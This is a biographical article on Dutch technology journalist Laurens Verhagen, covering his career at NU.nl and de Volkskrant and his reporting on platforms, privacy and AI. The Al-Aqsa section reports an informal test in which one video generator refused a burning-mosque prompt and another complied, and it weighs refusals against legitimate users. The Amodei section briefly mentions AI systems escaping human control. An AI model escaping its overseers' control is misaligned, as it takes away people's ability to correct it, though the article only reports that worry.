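# Laurens Verhagen, technology journalist at de Volkskrant

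## Philosophy studies and work for news websites, until 2013

Laurens Verhagen (born 1969) is a Dutch journalist who covers technology companies for the national daily de Volkskrant and writes a weekly column there on technology and artificial intelligence. He joined the newspaper's publisher, the Belgian-Dutch company DPG Media, in 2012, when it was called De Persgroep. Before that he ran NU.nl, an online-only news website that, according to DPG Media, started in 1999 and now reaches about 3 million visitors a day. The Finnish group Sanoma owned NU.nl when Verhagen ran it, and DPG Media has since bought it.

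### From philosophy to an IT news site

Verhagen studied philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and has no formal training in journalism. The fullest account of Verhagen's early career is a chapter by Herwin Thole in *De hoofdredacteur* (2011), Wijfjes and de Jong's edited collection of portraits of Dutch editors-in-chief. Thole interviewed Verhagen in May 2009 and also drew on columns and newspaper interviews, so most of the opinions in the chapter date from 2008 to 2010. The chapter gives no years for the degree.

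Verhagen first wanted to write about philosophy for a wider audience. In 1998 he became an editor at *Filosofie Magazine*, but he left a year later. By then he had become interested in other subjects and had discovered the internet, and he has stayed with it as a journalist ever since. From 1999 to 2006 he worked for Webwereld, a Dutch news site about information technology. Thole writes that he was in charge there for seven years, but the career summary printed with the chapter lists him as "editor/editor-in-chief" for the whole period. He probably started as an ordinary editor and took over later.

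In 2009 Verhagen told Thole that his philosophy degree was still very useful at work, though he did not say how, and that journalism is learned in the field. His years at Webwereld explain his later columns on AI at least as well as the degree does, since information technology was his daily work there well before he worked for any newspaper.

### Editor-in-chief of NU.nl

In 2006 Verhagen succeeded Rogier Swagerman as editor-in-chief of NU.nl. The site's format was a result of the dot-com crash, which forced NU.nl to dismiss six of its ten editors in 2001, two years after its launch. The remaining editors gave up background articles and kept to short news, while a contract with the ANP, the Dutch national news agency, supplied a constant stream of reports. This format proved very popular. Around 2010 the site drew 5.5 million unique visitors a month, well ahead of the website of the mass-market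 daily De Telegraaf. Verhagen told de Volkskrant in February 2010 that when he took the job he had doubted whether the growth could last.

The staff was small for such an audience. According to Wijfjes and de Jong's book, NU.nl and its sister sites had thirteen editors in total, four of them section heads. They sat at one cluster of desks and settled difficult questions on the spot. The head of the main site ran the daily news, while Verhagen supervised and joined in when a story was very large or a choice was awkward. By then he wrote only one article and three commentaries a month, besides a blog. NU.nl had no editorial statute, the document Dutch newsrooms usually use to protect their independence from the company's commercial side. Verhagen saw the value of one in principle but gave drafting it the lowest priority, because everyone on the staff knew where the line between the two was.

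In February 2008 the Belgian newspaper De Morgen ran an article headlined "NU.nl is superficial, and so it should be". The position Verhagen described to Thole a year later was more careful. He acknowledged that speed and quality conflict online and that growing competition made the problem worse. When a Turkish Airlines plane crashes, every newsroom covers it at once, so an editor who waits a day has a clearer account but has fallen behind the others. His working rule was that if the editors knew a report was correct but could not immediately reach the people whose comment they needed, they should publish it without waiting.

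Verhagen accepted that this would lead to mistakes, and he thought visitors would accept it too, as long as the site was open about how it worked. NU.nl named its sources, which he said some competitors found hard to do. Readers also wrote in to point out errors, sometimes abusively. The editors then corrected the article, and whoever had made the mistake replied to the reader. Verhagen considered this use of the crowd one of the site's strengths.

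The arrangement has some merit, but openness about sources does less than he suggested. Readers who see that a report comes from the ANP know where to look if it turns out to be wrong, but they can't tell from the credit that it is wrong, and a correction may well come after most people have read the first version. Verhagen's own impression was that visitors accepted the errors. The traffic figures are consistent with this, though people may also have kept coming because the site was quick, free and easy to read.

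Newspapers had a different complaint, that NU.nl had accustomed the Dutch to free news. Some critics called it a digital thief. Verhagen answered that NU.nl paid a great deal for its ANP subscription, but he understood the resentment. He said newspapers check an agency report by making a few telephone calls and then print it as their own article. NU.nl skipped the calls because they took time and staff that he preferred to use for original stories. Paying for the reports answers the charge of theft but not the economic complaint, because a publisher that gives away reports it has paid for can still make it harder for others to sell news.

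### Readers, new sites and advertisers

Verhagen also tried to involve readers in making the news. Some years before the interview, NU.nl set up Hier.nl, where people could post their own reports about events in their neighbourhood. It clearly failed, which he explained by saying that "people simply can't write". Readers had to do less on the later projects. On NUjij they posted links to news elsewhere and discussed it, and on NUfoto they uploaded news photographs, which the editors regularly used in their coverage of the events they showed. Readers supplied pictures, tips and corrections, while the staff wrote the articles.

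The NUjij name was still in use in 2022. DPG Media's review of that year, *NU.nl & NUjij are borrowing readers’ brains*, presents NUjij as NU.nl's "secret weapon". The article dates NUjij's launch to only four years earlier, which cannot be right for the site that Thole described. Presumably it refers to a new version under the old name.

Under Verhagen, NU.nl also added separate sections for sport (NUsport) and business (NUzakelijk). Thole compares the approach to Google's method of building a new site or function quickly, letting it grow into an independent product if it does well, and taking it down without much ceremony if it does not. Verhagen had a good deal of freedom in this, but no budget of his own. He first asked the technical staff whether an idea was feasible, then had to persuade the publisher and the management to pay for it. For Dnews.de, a German version of NU.nl, he needed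 the agreement of three boards in turn: Ilse Media's (NU.nl's original owner), Sanoma's, and that of Sanoma's international division. NU.nl was also early on Twitter, and the chapter describes it as the largest Dutch news site there, based on a list on Verhagen's own blog.

All of this depended on advertising, the site's only income. NU.nl had been profitable for several years, with a margin above Sanoma's average of 15 to 20 per cent. However, banner rates had fallen steeply, and advertisers wanted more conspicuous formats, which NU.nl could not afford to refuse. Verhagen said the newsroom and the commercial side must be completely separate, because credibility is fragile and a site that tampers with it loses its reason to exist. Sales staff regularly asked whether the editors could give an advertiser's product some attention. He always refused, and attributed the requests to naivety. He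 also thought an editor-in-chief should not personally bring in advertisers, because the editor might soon have to publish a critical article about one of them, and that client would find it very easy to phone the editor.

In practice, the separation was a little less strict. NUbijlage, the site's section for supplements, carried commercial pieces among the editorial ones, and advertorials also appeared between articles elsewhere. The internet provider XS4ALL, for instance, sponsored a debating proposition on whether people should install a virus scanner, with a supplement attached. Verhagen conceded that editorial and commercial content mixed here. His safeguards were the word "advertorial" in large letters, a different colour in the news sections, and a rule that no member of the editorial staff wrote such texts. The work was therefore kept separate, but readers had to rely on the label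 to tell the two kinds of content apart. This arrangement is defensible for a site without subscribers, but it is weaker than the principle he stated.

### The quarrel with the newspaper publishers

In 2009 a government commission under Elco Brinkman studied the future of the Dutch press, and Ronald Plasterk, the minister responsible for the media, planned subsidies to help newspapers move to digital publishing. Verhagen attacked the plans in the trade magazine *De Journalist*. He wrote that the "begging" exposed a decade of failed attempts by old media to start something new, and that companies willing to invest in new media only when the state shared the bill did not deserve the millions. He also objected that the money would distort competition, because outlets such as NU.nl would get none of it.

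Verhagen had an obvious interest, as the editor of the competitor that stood to be left out, but his first objection does not depend on it. If publishers had failed online because they had not tried hard enough, as he believed, a subsidy would pay for projects without making publishers more determined to see them succeed. He did not show, however, that effort was the main thing lacking. NU.nl had started without a printed paper to protect, and publishers who depended on subscriptions had better reasons to hesitate over free news than he acknowledged.

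In the February 2010 interview, he told de Volkskrant that he was still an enthusiastic newspaper reader. He complained that publishers had for years treated the internet as an appendage that only cost money, and that their websites now copied the NU.nl formula in a less orderly form. He advised them to work from their own strength instead of doing the same thing, advice that Wijfjes and de Jong's book uses as the title of the chapter. Within two years of the interview, he went to work for a newspaper publisher.

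### De Persgroep and the Volkskrant website

In September 2011, De Persgroep brought its online activities together in a division named Persgroep Digital, as Huijzer reported in *Persgroep bundelt online in Persgroep Digital* (2011). From October, a single management also ran its four Dutch titles: the popular daily AD, de Volkskrant, Trouw and Het Parool.

Verhagen's move to the new division became public on 7 February 2012. Huijzer (2012) reported it in *Laurens Verhagen naar de Persgroep Digital*, together with the appointment of Mick Van Loon, who had been editor-in-chief of the Belgian site HLN.be from its start and had made it the market leader in Belgium. Van Loon became editor-in-chief of "Popular Newssites", with final responsibility for AD.nl, HLN.be and the French-language 7sur7.be. Verhagen's exact title at the time is unconfirmed, but Patrick Van Waeyenberge, the director of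 Persgroep Digital, spoke of two editors-in-chief and of an ambition to lead both the broad and the "quality" market in the Netherlands and Belgium. As Van Loon had the broad market, Verhagen must have had the quality titles, including de Volkskrant, where he next appears.

His stated reason was that De Persgroep was a bulwark of journalism that also had an incredible amount of ambition online. Three years earlier, he had criticized newspaper publishers for lacking such ambition. Praise of this kind is common when people change employers, and it does not explain why he wanted to leave NU.nl.

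By the summer of 2013 he was online editor-in-chief of de Volkskrant, responsible for its website rather than the whole paper. On 11 July he disclosed that a new site was coming, centred on sharing all content. inct's *Volkskrant wordt 100% deelbaar* (2013), which took the news from the website Dode Bomen ("Dead Trees"), adds that the site might take a few more months and that Verhagen said he could not wait. The publisher's other titles might follow, depending on how things went at de Volkskrant.

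The only reason the trade report gives is his conviction that sharing should be encouraged. The idea suits someone who had spent six years at a site where visitors shared links on NUjij, but it was bolder at de Volkskrant than it would have been at NU.nl. When a reader shares an article, a free site gains a visitor and some advertising income, while a newspaper with paying subscribers gains the visitor but may be giving away what it sells. That could be why De Persgroep meant to try the plan on one title first.

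In October 2013 De Persgroep announced VKplus, an entirely new Volkskrant platform that it expected to finish that autumn. Readers could use it to follow subjects, articles and columnists they chose, and advertisers could reach them with the right message at the right moment, according to inct's *Volkskrant komt met VKplus, een interactief platform* (2013). The announcement focuses on readers' personal selections and mentions neither sharing articles with others nor Verhagen. The timing fits the "few months" of July, so VKplus may have been the site he had in mind, or a separate product developed alongside it. It is unconfirmed whether every Volkskrant article became shareable, or whether AD, Trouw or Het Parool took the same step.

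## Reporting on technology companies and digital society, from 2014

Some time after 2013, Verhagen stopped running the Volkskrant website and became a reporter. The change may well date from 2014, but this is unconfirmed. The closest evidence is Journa's *Laurens Verhagen*, an automatic index of his articles that starts in that year. Verhagen had also kept writing while he ran NU.nl, so articles from 2014 don't prove that he had already left the website job. It is also unclear whether he asked for the change or the publisher wanted someone else in the job.

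Verhagen covers technology, but it is unclear which desk he belongs to, since a newspaper can place technology reporters under science, under economics or on a desk of their own. His articles *Apple gaat Google’s chatbot Gemini gebruiken* (2026) and *Anthropic-oprichter Dario Amodei bouwt aan AI en waarschuwt er tegelijk ook voor* (2026) appeared in the technology section of the Volkskrant website. Editors filed *Google geeft nu antwoorden met een chatbot* (2025), which gives readers advice, under "better living", and *Yuval Noah Harari orakelt in ‘Nexus’ over AI* (2024), which is about a book, under books. In print, a long article of his from 2022 appeared in the Books & Science pages with the label "Technology". These headings help readers find articles and don't necessarily show which desk assigned them. The simplest reading is that he holds a technology post, but whether it falls under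 science or economics is unconfirmed.

By mid-December 2024 Journa had counted 1,118 articles by Verhagen, or about two a week over eleven years. The count is approximate because an automatic index can miss articles and may count one twice when two newspapers print it. Journa also lists his work in the Belgian newspapers De Morgen and HLN, the Belgian weekly Humo, the business site De Ondernemer, NU.nl and the Christian daily Nederlands Dagblad. All of these except Nederlands Dagblad belong to DPG Media, so his articles probably appear in them more because the publisher reuses its own material than because other editors seek him out. Verhagen has no confirmed book, podcast series, prize or regular broadcast appearance.

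### Privacy and dependence on American companies

On 25 January 2020 de Volkskrant printed a story by Verhagen and Niels Waarlo on how well the big technology companies know their users. HackerNoon's *Great Frightening Front Page Creative from Amsterdam This Morning* (2020), an admiring blog post, describes the newspaper's front page, which paired the question of whether Google and Facebook know people better than their partners do with a picture that combined the horror films *The Shining* and *Psycho*.

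The story referred to "How Companies Learn Your Secrets", a 2012 New York Times article about the American retailer Target. Target's analysts had used customers' purchases to work out who was probably pregnant. In the best-known case, a father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after the company sent her advertisements for baby products. The case shows why it is difficult to protect privacy by keeping secrets. The daughter had told the shop nothing, and each purchase was harmless on its own, but together they resembled those of other pregnant customers. However, the case is only indirect evidence about Google and Facebook, since it concerns a shop and its own sales records, and a single striking example doesn't show how often such guesses are wrong.

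Verhagen and Waarlo also gave readers six tips, which HackerNoon passes on:

- use the settings at Google and Facebook to refuse some of the data collection;
- choose a browser designed for privacy, such as Brave;
- install software that blocks advertisements and cookies, such as Ghostery;
- browse in incognito mode, which erases cookies when the user closes the browser;
- limit what the apps on a smartphone may do, and on Android switch off Google's personalised advertising;
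- for those who want to go furthest, combine a VPN, which routes traffic through another company's server, with the anonymity network Tor.

Some of the tips are much more effective than others. Blocking software stops many trackers from loading, whereas incognito mode mainly clears browsing data from the user's own device. Websites can still record the visit, and Google can still identify anyone who logs in to it in an incognito window. The first tip depends on the companies, which design the settings and decide what users can refuse. All six tips rely on the reader to act, as newspaper advice usually does. Two years later, Verhagen interviewed someone who no longer believed that individual action could change the internet.

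Institutions face a similar problem. In June 2021 Verhagen's *NPO wil onafhankelijk van big tech blijven* ("NPO wants to stay independent of big tech") covered the Dutch public broadcaster. It ran under the label "Media", another sign that his work was not tied to one section. A broadcaster can depend on technology companies for computing, and also for its audience if viewers find its programmes through YouTube or Facebook. The Dutch government depends on them for computing on a large scale. Every ministry uses public cloud services (computing and storage rented from an outside company), and the government buys more than half of the important ones from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Switching is harder for a ministry than for a private user, who can install another browser in a few minutes, because the ministry would have to move its files and software and change its staff's daily routines.

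### Three remedies for the internet

Verhagen's *Het internet, maar sterk verbeterd* ("The internet, but greatly improved"), published on 20 August 2022, is a double interview about what might change all this. Geert Lovink, who teaches and researches media studies at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, had a new book called *Stuck on the Platform: Reclaiming the Internet*. Rudy van Belkom, director of the Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek, a Dutch foundation that studies the future of technology, also had a new book, *Alive and Clicking*, in which he tries to redesign the internet mainly for the sake of democracy.

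Verhagen describes the problem largely in his own voice. He recalls *The Net Delusion* (2011), in which the critic Evgeny Morozov warned about social media and technology companies while most people were still enthusiastic about the internet. Verhagen writes that the problems have only grown since then. The companies have become richer and more powerful, and the results include disinformation, data grabbing, "perverse" revenue models and addictive apps. He adds that people click on buttons without thinking and so hand over their data voluntarily. He presents all this as settled, and nobody in the article disputes it. His 2013 plan for the Volkskrant site would have relied in good part on the social networks he now described as a problem, although a newspaper can want readers from social networks and still object to how the networks treat them.

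Verhagen is more detached about the solutions that were fashionable at the time. Enthusiasts were promoting "web3", a version of the internet built on the blockchain. The blockchain is a decentralised digital logbook that is supposed to make central authorities unnecessary. In June 2022 the American magazine Wired had put a new internet on its cover, billed as "100% Less Evil", and Verhagen found the same mood at TNW, a technology festival in Zaandam. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, admitted there that he had not foreseen the rise of large, closed sites with their own rules. His new company was working on digital vaults where people would store their own data. Lovink and Van Belkom both told Verhagen that neither web3 nor the vaults would cure everything, and he groups their alternatives under three headings.

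#### Wiser citizens and politicians

Under the first heading, Verhagen calls for citizens and politicians who understand the media better. He writes that the problem would be over if people stopped using the apps that consume their data, but they stay because the apps are convenient and addictive and because their friends use them. The last reason is the hardest for an individual to overcome, since someone who quits a messaging service on their own loses contact with the people on it and has little effect on the service.

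Lovink no longer believes that consumers can bring about large changes. He told Verhagen, with regret, that every attempt to start something through individual behaviour had come to nothing, though he thinks turning off notifications helps a little. His book also acknowledges that the many critical books about the internet have had little effect so far. "The message isn't getting through," he said. His conclusion about consumers rests on long experience, and the article gives no figures for it. It also concerns changing the internet as a whole, so the privacy tips of 2020 could still help the people who follow them.

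Van Belkom puts more trust in education, and he wants people to learn about human nature. He said people blame algorithms when disinformation spreads faster than other news, but people also look for news that confirms their prejudices. He thinks young people handle technology better than adults often assume, and that politicians fall short. The most recent online voting guide had contained no statements about technology, and the party manifestos hardly mentioned it.

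The article's example is a vote in the lower house of parliament. On the day of the report on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, the house passed a law giving public bodies and private parties very wide powers to share citizens' personal data. The passage has no quotation marks, so the example could be Verhagen's own or a paraphrase of Van Belkom, who then wonders whether politicians lack a moral compass rather than interest. The timing is striking, but it is weak evidence of indifference, because members who voted for the law may have thought about it and wanted the powers. Oddly, neither man says much to support the heading. Lovink has given up on consumers, and Van Belkom says he does not necessarily mean media literacy.

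#### Regulation

Van Belkom made most of the case for the second remedy. In the half of the article on the facing page of de Volkskrant (2022), he argued that companies with so much power need firm rules. He was most interested in the Digital Markets Act, an EU law due to apply from 2023 that places extra duties on the largest platforms. One of these duties is interoperability, the ability of separate services to work together. Van Belkom called it absurd that a WhatsApp user could not send a message to someone on Signal, a smaller rival. If the law forced companies to make this possible, people could more easily choose Signal, and regulation could lead to innovation.

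This is the most practical proposal in the article because it addresses one of Verhagen's reasons for staying: people could switch services and still keep in touch with their friends. It does nothing about convenience or addiction, and it works only if the smaller service chooses to connect. Under the Act, a company such as Meta, which owns WhatsApp, must open its messaging service when another provider asks, but Signal is not required to ask.

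The Act began to apply in May 2023. That September the European Commission named the first six companies subject to it (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and gave them until March 2024 to comply. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Change has been slower in messaging, where Meta announced in November 2025 that European WhatsApp users would be able to exchange messages with users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. The law has therefore led to the kind of connection Van Belkom wanted, though not with the service he named.

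Lovink had a different reservation. He said all the new legislation was a response to "web 2.0", the generation of platforms that began to develop around 2003. He told de Volkskrant that the danger now came mainly from China, because Chinese companies made a large share of the drones and smart cameras in use, "so the images go to China". Verhagen doesn't challenge this, although a camera made by a Chinese company doesn't necessarily send its images to China. That depends on whether the camera sends them to the manufacturer's servers and who has access to those servers. Lovink's general point about timing is stronger, because legislators usually need years to agree on a law and the market changes in the meantime.

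#### A public infrastructure

The last section is headed with the claim that technology companies should not be allowed to design public space. Neither man expects fundamental innovation from the present giants. Lovink fears that innovation will stop, since a Google or Facebook without competitors would have no reason to pursue it, and Van Belkom adds that such companies have no interest in making themselves unnecessary. Van Belkom says he does not mind Facebook owning a shop, as long as it does not own the whole street. Verhagen explains the comparison by saying that people behave on social media as if they were in a public place, but the companies own the place, make the rules and decide who gets in. Van Belkom concludes that the internet's infrastructure should be neutral.

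Lovink goes further and wants changes in every layer, from the undersea cables to the apps. In his book, he calls this a "techno-social exodus movement", which would dismantle the big companies' large data centres, encourage alternative platforms and build the internet as public infrastructure. An exodus requires people to leave, but Lovink had just said that appeals to individuals had failed. Both positions can hold if people would leave together once better alternatives existed, but the article does not discuss who would pay for or run those alternatives. Lovink and Van Belkom both concede that change will be difficult and recommend trying as many things as possible.

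Lovink expects the decisive changes to come from outside. He credits Morozov as the first to say that the internet adapts to the world and not the other way round. De Volkskrant gives two examples: the enormous growth in the use of video-meeting software during the pandemic, and the walls that Russia and China have put up around their parts of the internet. The article ends with the question of hope. Van Belkom is hopeful but not optimistic, because an optimist would expect things to come right by themselves. After a long silence, Lovink said he preferred to talk about urgency, without which there would be no hope.

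## AI as a main subject, from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months after Verhagen's double interview about the internet. By the spring of 2025 he had a weekly column in de Volkskrant, described in a standing note as a look at the most striking events in tech and AI. AI probably became a regular part of his work between those dates. The column's start date is unconfirmed.

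### From platforms to AI

Verhagen's confirmed articles from before ChatGPT are about platforms, privacy and dependence on American companies. Software that learns from data appears in them mainly as a way for companies to study and steer their customers. AI is the subject of the later articles. Verhagen reviewed a book about it in October 2024 and gave advice on Google's AI answers in June 2025. In early 2026 he wrote about Apple's use of Google's chatbot Gemini, AI in schools and the head of the AI company Anthropic.

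These articles show a change of subject, but they are too few to show how much of his work is about AI. Journa lists at least six articles by him in the four weeks up to 15 December 2024. If he still writes about two a week, his average since 2014, the column makes up roughly half of his output, and it also covers technology news that has little to do with AI. He may well have written about AI before ChatGPT, because it had been in the news for years, for instance when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but no such article is confirmed.

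AI could have become Verhagen's main subject without any new interest on his part. ChatGPT let readers try an AI system themselves, and Google, Microsoft and Meta, which technology reporters already covered, soon built similar systems into their products. Anyone who kept reporting on those companies would have ended up writing about AI.

Other reporters at de Volkskrant also cover AI. In September 2026 the newspaper reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten used AI for a third of his social media posts. His party, D66, saw no problem with this, but experts told the newspaper that it damaged his credibility. According to NPO Radio 1's *Volkskrant* (2026), the investigative journalist Willem Feenstra explained the findings on air. The government information service had denied any use of AI on Jetten's official accounts, but in a follow-up the newspaper checked them with the detection program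 Pangram, which marked five posts as AI-generated. Joop's *Volkskrant betrapt Jetten op liegen over zijn AI-verslaving*, a scornful piece on the broadcaster BNNVARA's opinion site, quotes the follow-up at length without naming its author. No confirmed byline connects Verhagen with either story.

### The Al-Aqsa column

Verhagen's column in de Volkskrant of 25 April 2025 is titled "AI-Aqsamoskee", a joke based on how the "Al" in Al-Aqsa looks like "AI" in many typefaces. He admits that as a technology journalist he perks up whenever he sees those two letters, so news about the mosque usually disappoints him. That week the news did involve both AI and the mosque, but he was disappointed again.

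The piece was prompted by a video on X that shows the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem burning and a Jewish temple rising from the flames, to the sound of Hebrew singing. Verhagen writes that far-right Israeli settlers spread it. *AI-Generated Video Fuels Tension Over Al-Aqsa Mosque* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the images more vaguely to "extremist Hebrew accounts" and mentions a demolition instead of a fire. An AI system wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence against Verhagen's version, but he gives no source.

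Verhagen writes that the video was obviously fake, and that this no longer mattered. It caused great outrage in the Arab world, where leaders saw it as a threat and an incitement to violence. His point that the fakery no longer mattered is the most interesting in the column, because the usual worry about fake video is that people will believe it. Labels and detection programs can help people who might otherwise be deceived, but they do little about a video that enrages people who already know it is fake.

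Verhagen connects the video with a warning Barack Obama gave earlier that month. Obama, a frequent victim of deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people), expected more fake images to come. He said everyone would have to make a new effort to find out what was true and to understand how images can feed anger and resentment instead of hope. Verhagen writes that Obama is right to fear this, and that the makers of the video wanted exactly that anger and resentment.

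He then tried two of the tools that let anyone make such videos easily, asking Google's Veo 2 and OpenAI's Sora for a burning mosque. Veo 2 refused with a message that it could not generate images containing violence or hate. Sora produced two versions. Verhagen concluded that Google builds in clear restrictions, while OpenAI leaves out all guardrails. He writes that OpenAI had still prided itself on its safety measures a year or eighteen months earlier, but no longer had any reason to keep them in the political climate of the United States. It now also allowed images of celebrities.

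This one informal trial shows that Sora would make a video of a burning mosque, but not that it had no safeguards. When OpenAI launched the tool in December 2024, it said it was blocking sexual deepfakes and material showing the sexual abuse of children. The column does not give the exact wording of the request or say whether the test was repeated. Verhagen also does not establish which tool produced the Al-Aqsa video.

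Refusing may not always be right, either. An Australian visitor set fire to the Al-Aqsa mosque in 1969, and a history teacher or documentary maker could have a good reason to show that fire. Their request might look exactly like one from somebody who wants to provoke a riot, so the company has to choose which mistake to risk. Google's choice denies some legitimate users a video, while OpenAI's makes provocation easier. Verhagen clearly prefers Google's choice. He has a good case when the subject is a holy place at the centre of a violent conflict, but he does not discuss the legitimate users who would be refused.

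His political explanation is plausible, though he gives no evidence for it. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a different reason when the company relaxed the rules for its image generator in March 2025. Jang wrote that OpenAI wanted to replace blanket refusals on sensitive subjects with more precise rules aimed at real-world harm, though the company may have had other reasons that it didn't publish.

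The column ends by returning to Obama. Someone shared the video of his warning in a chat group where Verhagen and others exchange experiences with AI. One member asked whether this was the real Obama or AI, and another replied that it would be incredibly convincing AI. "The seed of doubt has been sown," Verhagen writes. Two messages from people who already think a lot about AI don't show how common such doubt is. But stricter rules at OpenAI would not remove the problem he describes. Once good fakes exist, real recordings lose some of their value as evidence, and a politician caught on camera can claim the footage is fake.

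#### What happened to Sora

OpenAI released a successor, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the videos. The company added visible watermarks and required living people's consent before other users could depict them, partly reversing the permissiveness about celebrities that Verhagen had criticised. The fakes continued, and within a week of the release the regional newspaper Dagblad van het Noorden ran Vroegop's *Sora 2 app van OpenAI maakt realistische nepnieuwsvideo's* ("OpenAI's Sora 2 app makes realistic fake news videos", 2025).

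Mosques remained a target. In December the fact-checking site Misbar (2025) found that a series of videos that seemed to show hackers taking over mosque loudspeakers had been made with Sora. The videos spread from TikTok to X and Facebook, where the page Betar Worldwide shared one, asking which song people would prefer. Some viewers thought they were funny. A rule against violent images, like the one cited in Veo 2's response, would probably not have stopped the videos, since ridicule need not involve violence. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora.

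### Advice for readers and a visit to a school

Verhagen also writes practical advice about AI. On 27 June 2025 he published "Google now gives answers with a chatbot: four tips for dealing with that sensibly". His privacy tips of 2020 had mostly helped readers keep companies at a distance. The 2025 headline implies that readers will come across AI answers anyway, which is realistic, because Google shows them in search results even to people who never chose to use a chatbot.

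For *Op deze vmbo-school mogen leerlingen AI gebruiken* (2 February 2026), Verhagen and de Zwaan visited the Maarten van Rossem school in Arnhem, which offers vmbo, the pre-vocational type of Dutch secondary education. Wim van der Schouw, a 74-year-old teacher who had returned from retirement, had used a trial to persuade the cautious management to let pupils use AI. Nine final-year pupils who were doing badly in mathematics practised with AI-supported exams. All nine passed, and their average mark rose from 4.5 to 7.5 out of 10.

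The introduction printed above the article credits the apps with this rise. Further on, Verhagen and de Zwaan write more cautiously that the rise cannot be separated from the intensive guidance the pupils received, since a teacher gave extra explanation where necessary. With only nine pupils and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of it came from the AI, the teacher or the extra practice. Pupils selected for their low marks also tend to do somewhat better the next time without any special help.

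The school hardly uses ChatGPT. Teachers build closed apps for their own subjects, which Van der Schouw believes reduces privacy risks and wrong answers. The drama teacher, Roos Veenvliet, has one that asks pupils who their characters are and where the story takes place, then turns the answers into a script. She had feared that AI would undermine a subject that depends on creativity, but now sees pupils gain confidence because they find it easier to begin.

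The critics in the article object to more than chatbots' mistakes. Remco Pijpers of Kennisnet, a foundation for technology in education, thinks schools put far too much emphasis on prompting (writing instructions for a chatbot) when pupils should learn to keep some distance from technology. He also fears that software such as Microsoft's Reading Coach will turn teachers into guides who track their pupils using graphs on a screen. Siri Beerends, a cultural sociologist, wants pupils to learn that AI is not intelligent and depends on human labour and scarce raw materials. Beerends also said that a pupil given a chatbot as a homework tutor may feel neglected, even if the marks improve.

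Tom Naberink, who teaches in higher vocational education and develops AI tools for schools, agreed with part of the criticism. He said most pupils let AI do their thinking and hardly check the result. But he also said AI tutors are now about as reliable as the average subject teacher, and that individual help of this quality used to require expensive private lessons. This claim matters a great deal for pupils whose parents can't help with homework, but Naberink has an interest in it and the article offers no measurements to support it.

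Verhagen and de Zwaan do not side with any of these people. They write in their own voice that technology could make learning easier and more efficient, but risks clashing with schools' central task of educating critical citizens. They also report that the education ministry's new targets for digital literacy are so open-ended that schools often depend on outside advisers or commercial providers for their policy. Pijpers adds that schools sometimes depend on the technology companies themselves, a worry also found in Verhagen's earlier reporting on platforms.

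### Harari's *Nexus*

On 4 October 2024, Verhagen reviewed *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, which had come out less than four weeks earlier. In the review's headline, Harari "orakelt" (speaks like an oracle) about AI and regularly "vertilt zich", a Dutch expression for trying to lift too much. The headline is critical, but newspaper editors often write headlines and may state a verdict more sharply than the reviewer does.

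Harari's main claim about AI is that it is an agent and not a tool, as he explained in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels. A printing press reproduces whatever people decide to print, but Harari argues that an AI system can make decisions, produce ideas and influence which ideas spread. Every earlier information network needed people to pass things on, while computers can now communicate with each other directly.

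One of the book's examples is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. Nobody at the company selected those posts one by one, which supports Harari's use of the word "agent". But people had set the goal of holding users' attention, so the algorithms could also be called a badly designed tool. "Agent" has become more apt since 2024, because AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. The word still doesn't settle how much responsibility belongs to the companies that build and run them.

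The American book magazine Kirkus was much more favourable. It gave *Nexus* a star, its mark for exceptional titles, and judged the book a successful follow-up to Harari's earlier bestseller. It also called his view of information "intriguing". Harari argues that most information creates new realities by tying things together rather than trying to represent reality. The Kirkus review opens with the history, while the Dutch headline is about AI, so a reader who admires the history but distrusts the predictions could agree with both verdicts.

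The Al-Aqsa video fits Harari's view of information rather well. In a column six months later, Verhagen wrote that the video was clearly a fake but had real consequences. He did not mention Harari.

### Amodei and the larger risks

On 24 February 2026 Verhagen published an article about Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The headline describes Amodei as building AI and warning about it at the same time, but does not accuse him of hypocrisy.

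A month earlier, on 26 January, Amodei had published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether society is ready. *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (Desmarais, 2026) puts the political danger first, reporting Amodei's warning that without regulation AI could lead to autocratic governments that use it to suppress their populations. Amodei also wrote about AI systems that escape human control, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and job losses.

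In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies include research into how AI models work internally, laws requiring companies to disclose risks, and limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Amodei argued that halting AI or slowing it substantially was not feasible, because other companies or countries would carry on.

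This is also the usual defence of Anthropic's position. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the argument goes, it is better to have cautious companies among the leaders, where they can do safety research on the best models and influence the rules. Critics reply that each additional leading company gives the others a reason to hurry, and that warning people about a product's enormous power is also good advertising for it. Amodei's sincerity does not settle the disagreement, which is mostly about whether Anthropic makes its competitors more careful or just faster.

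There is no confirmed statement by Verhagen on human extinction, loss of control over AI, a pause in its development or AI legislation, including from the second half of 2026. The opinions of Amodei, Pijpers or Beerends can't be taken as his, since reporters often write about people they disagree with. His clearest published position is still in the Al-Aqsa column, where he wrote that fake images are a growing danger and that technology companies "by no means always" behave responsibly. He also criticised OpenAI there for dropping its own safeguards, but did not call for a law requiring them.
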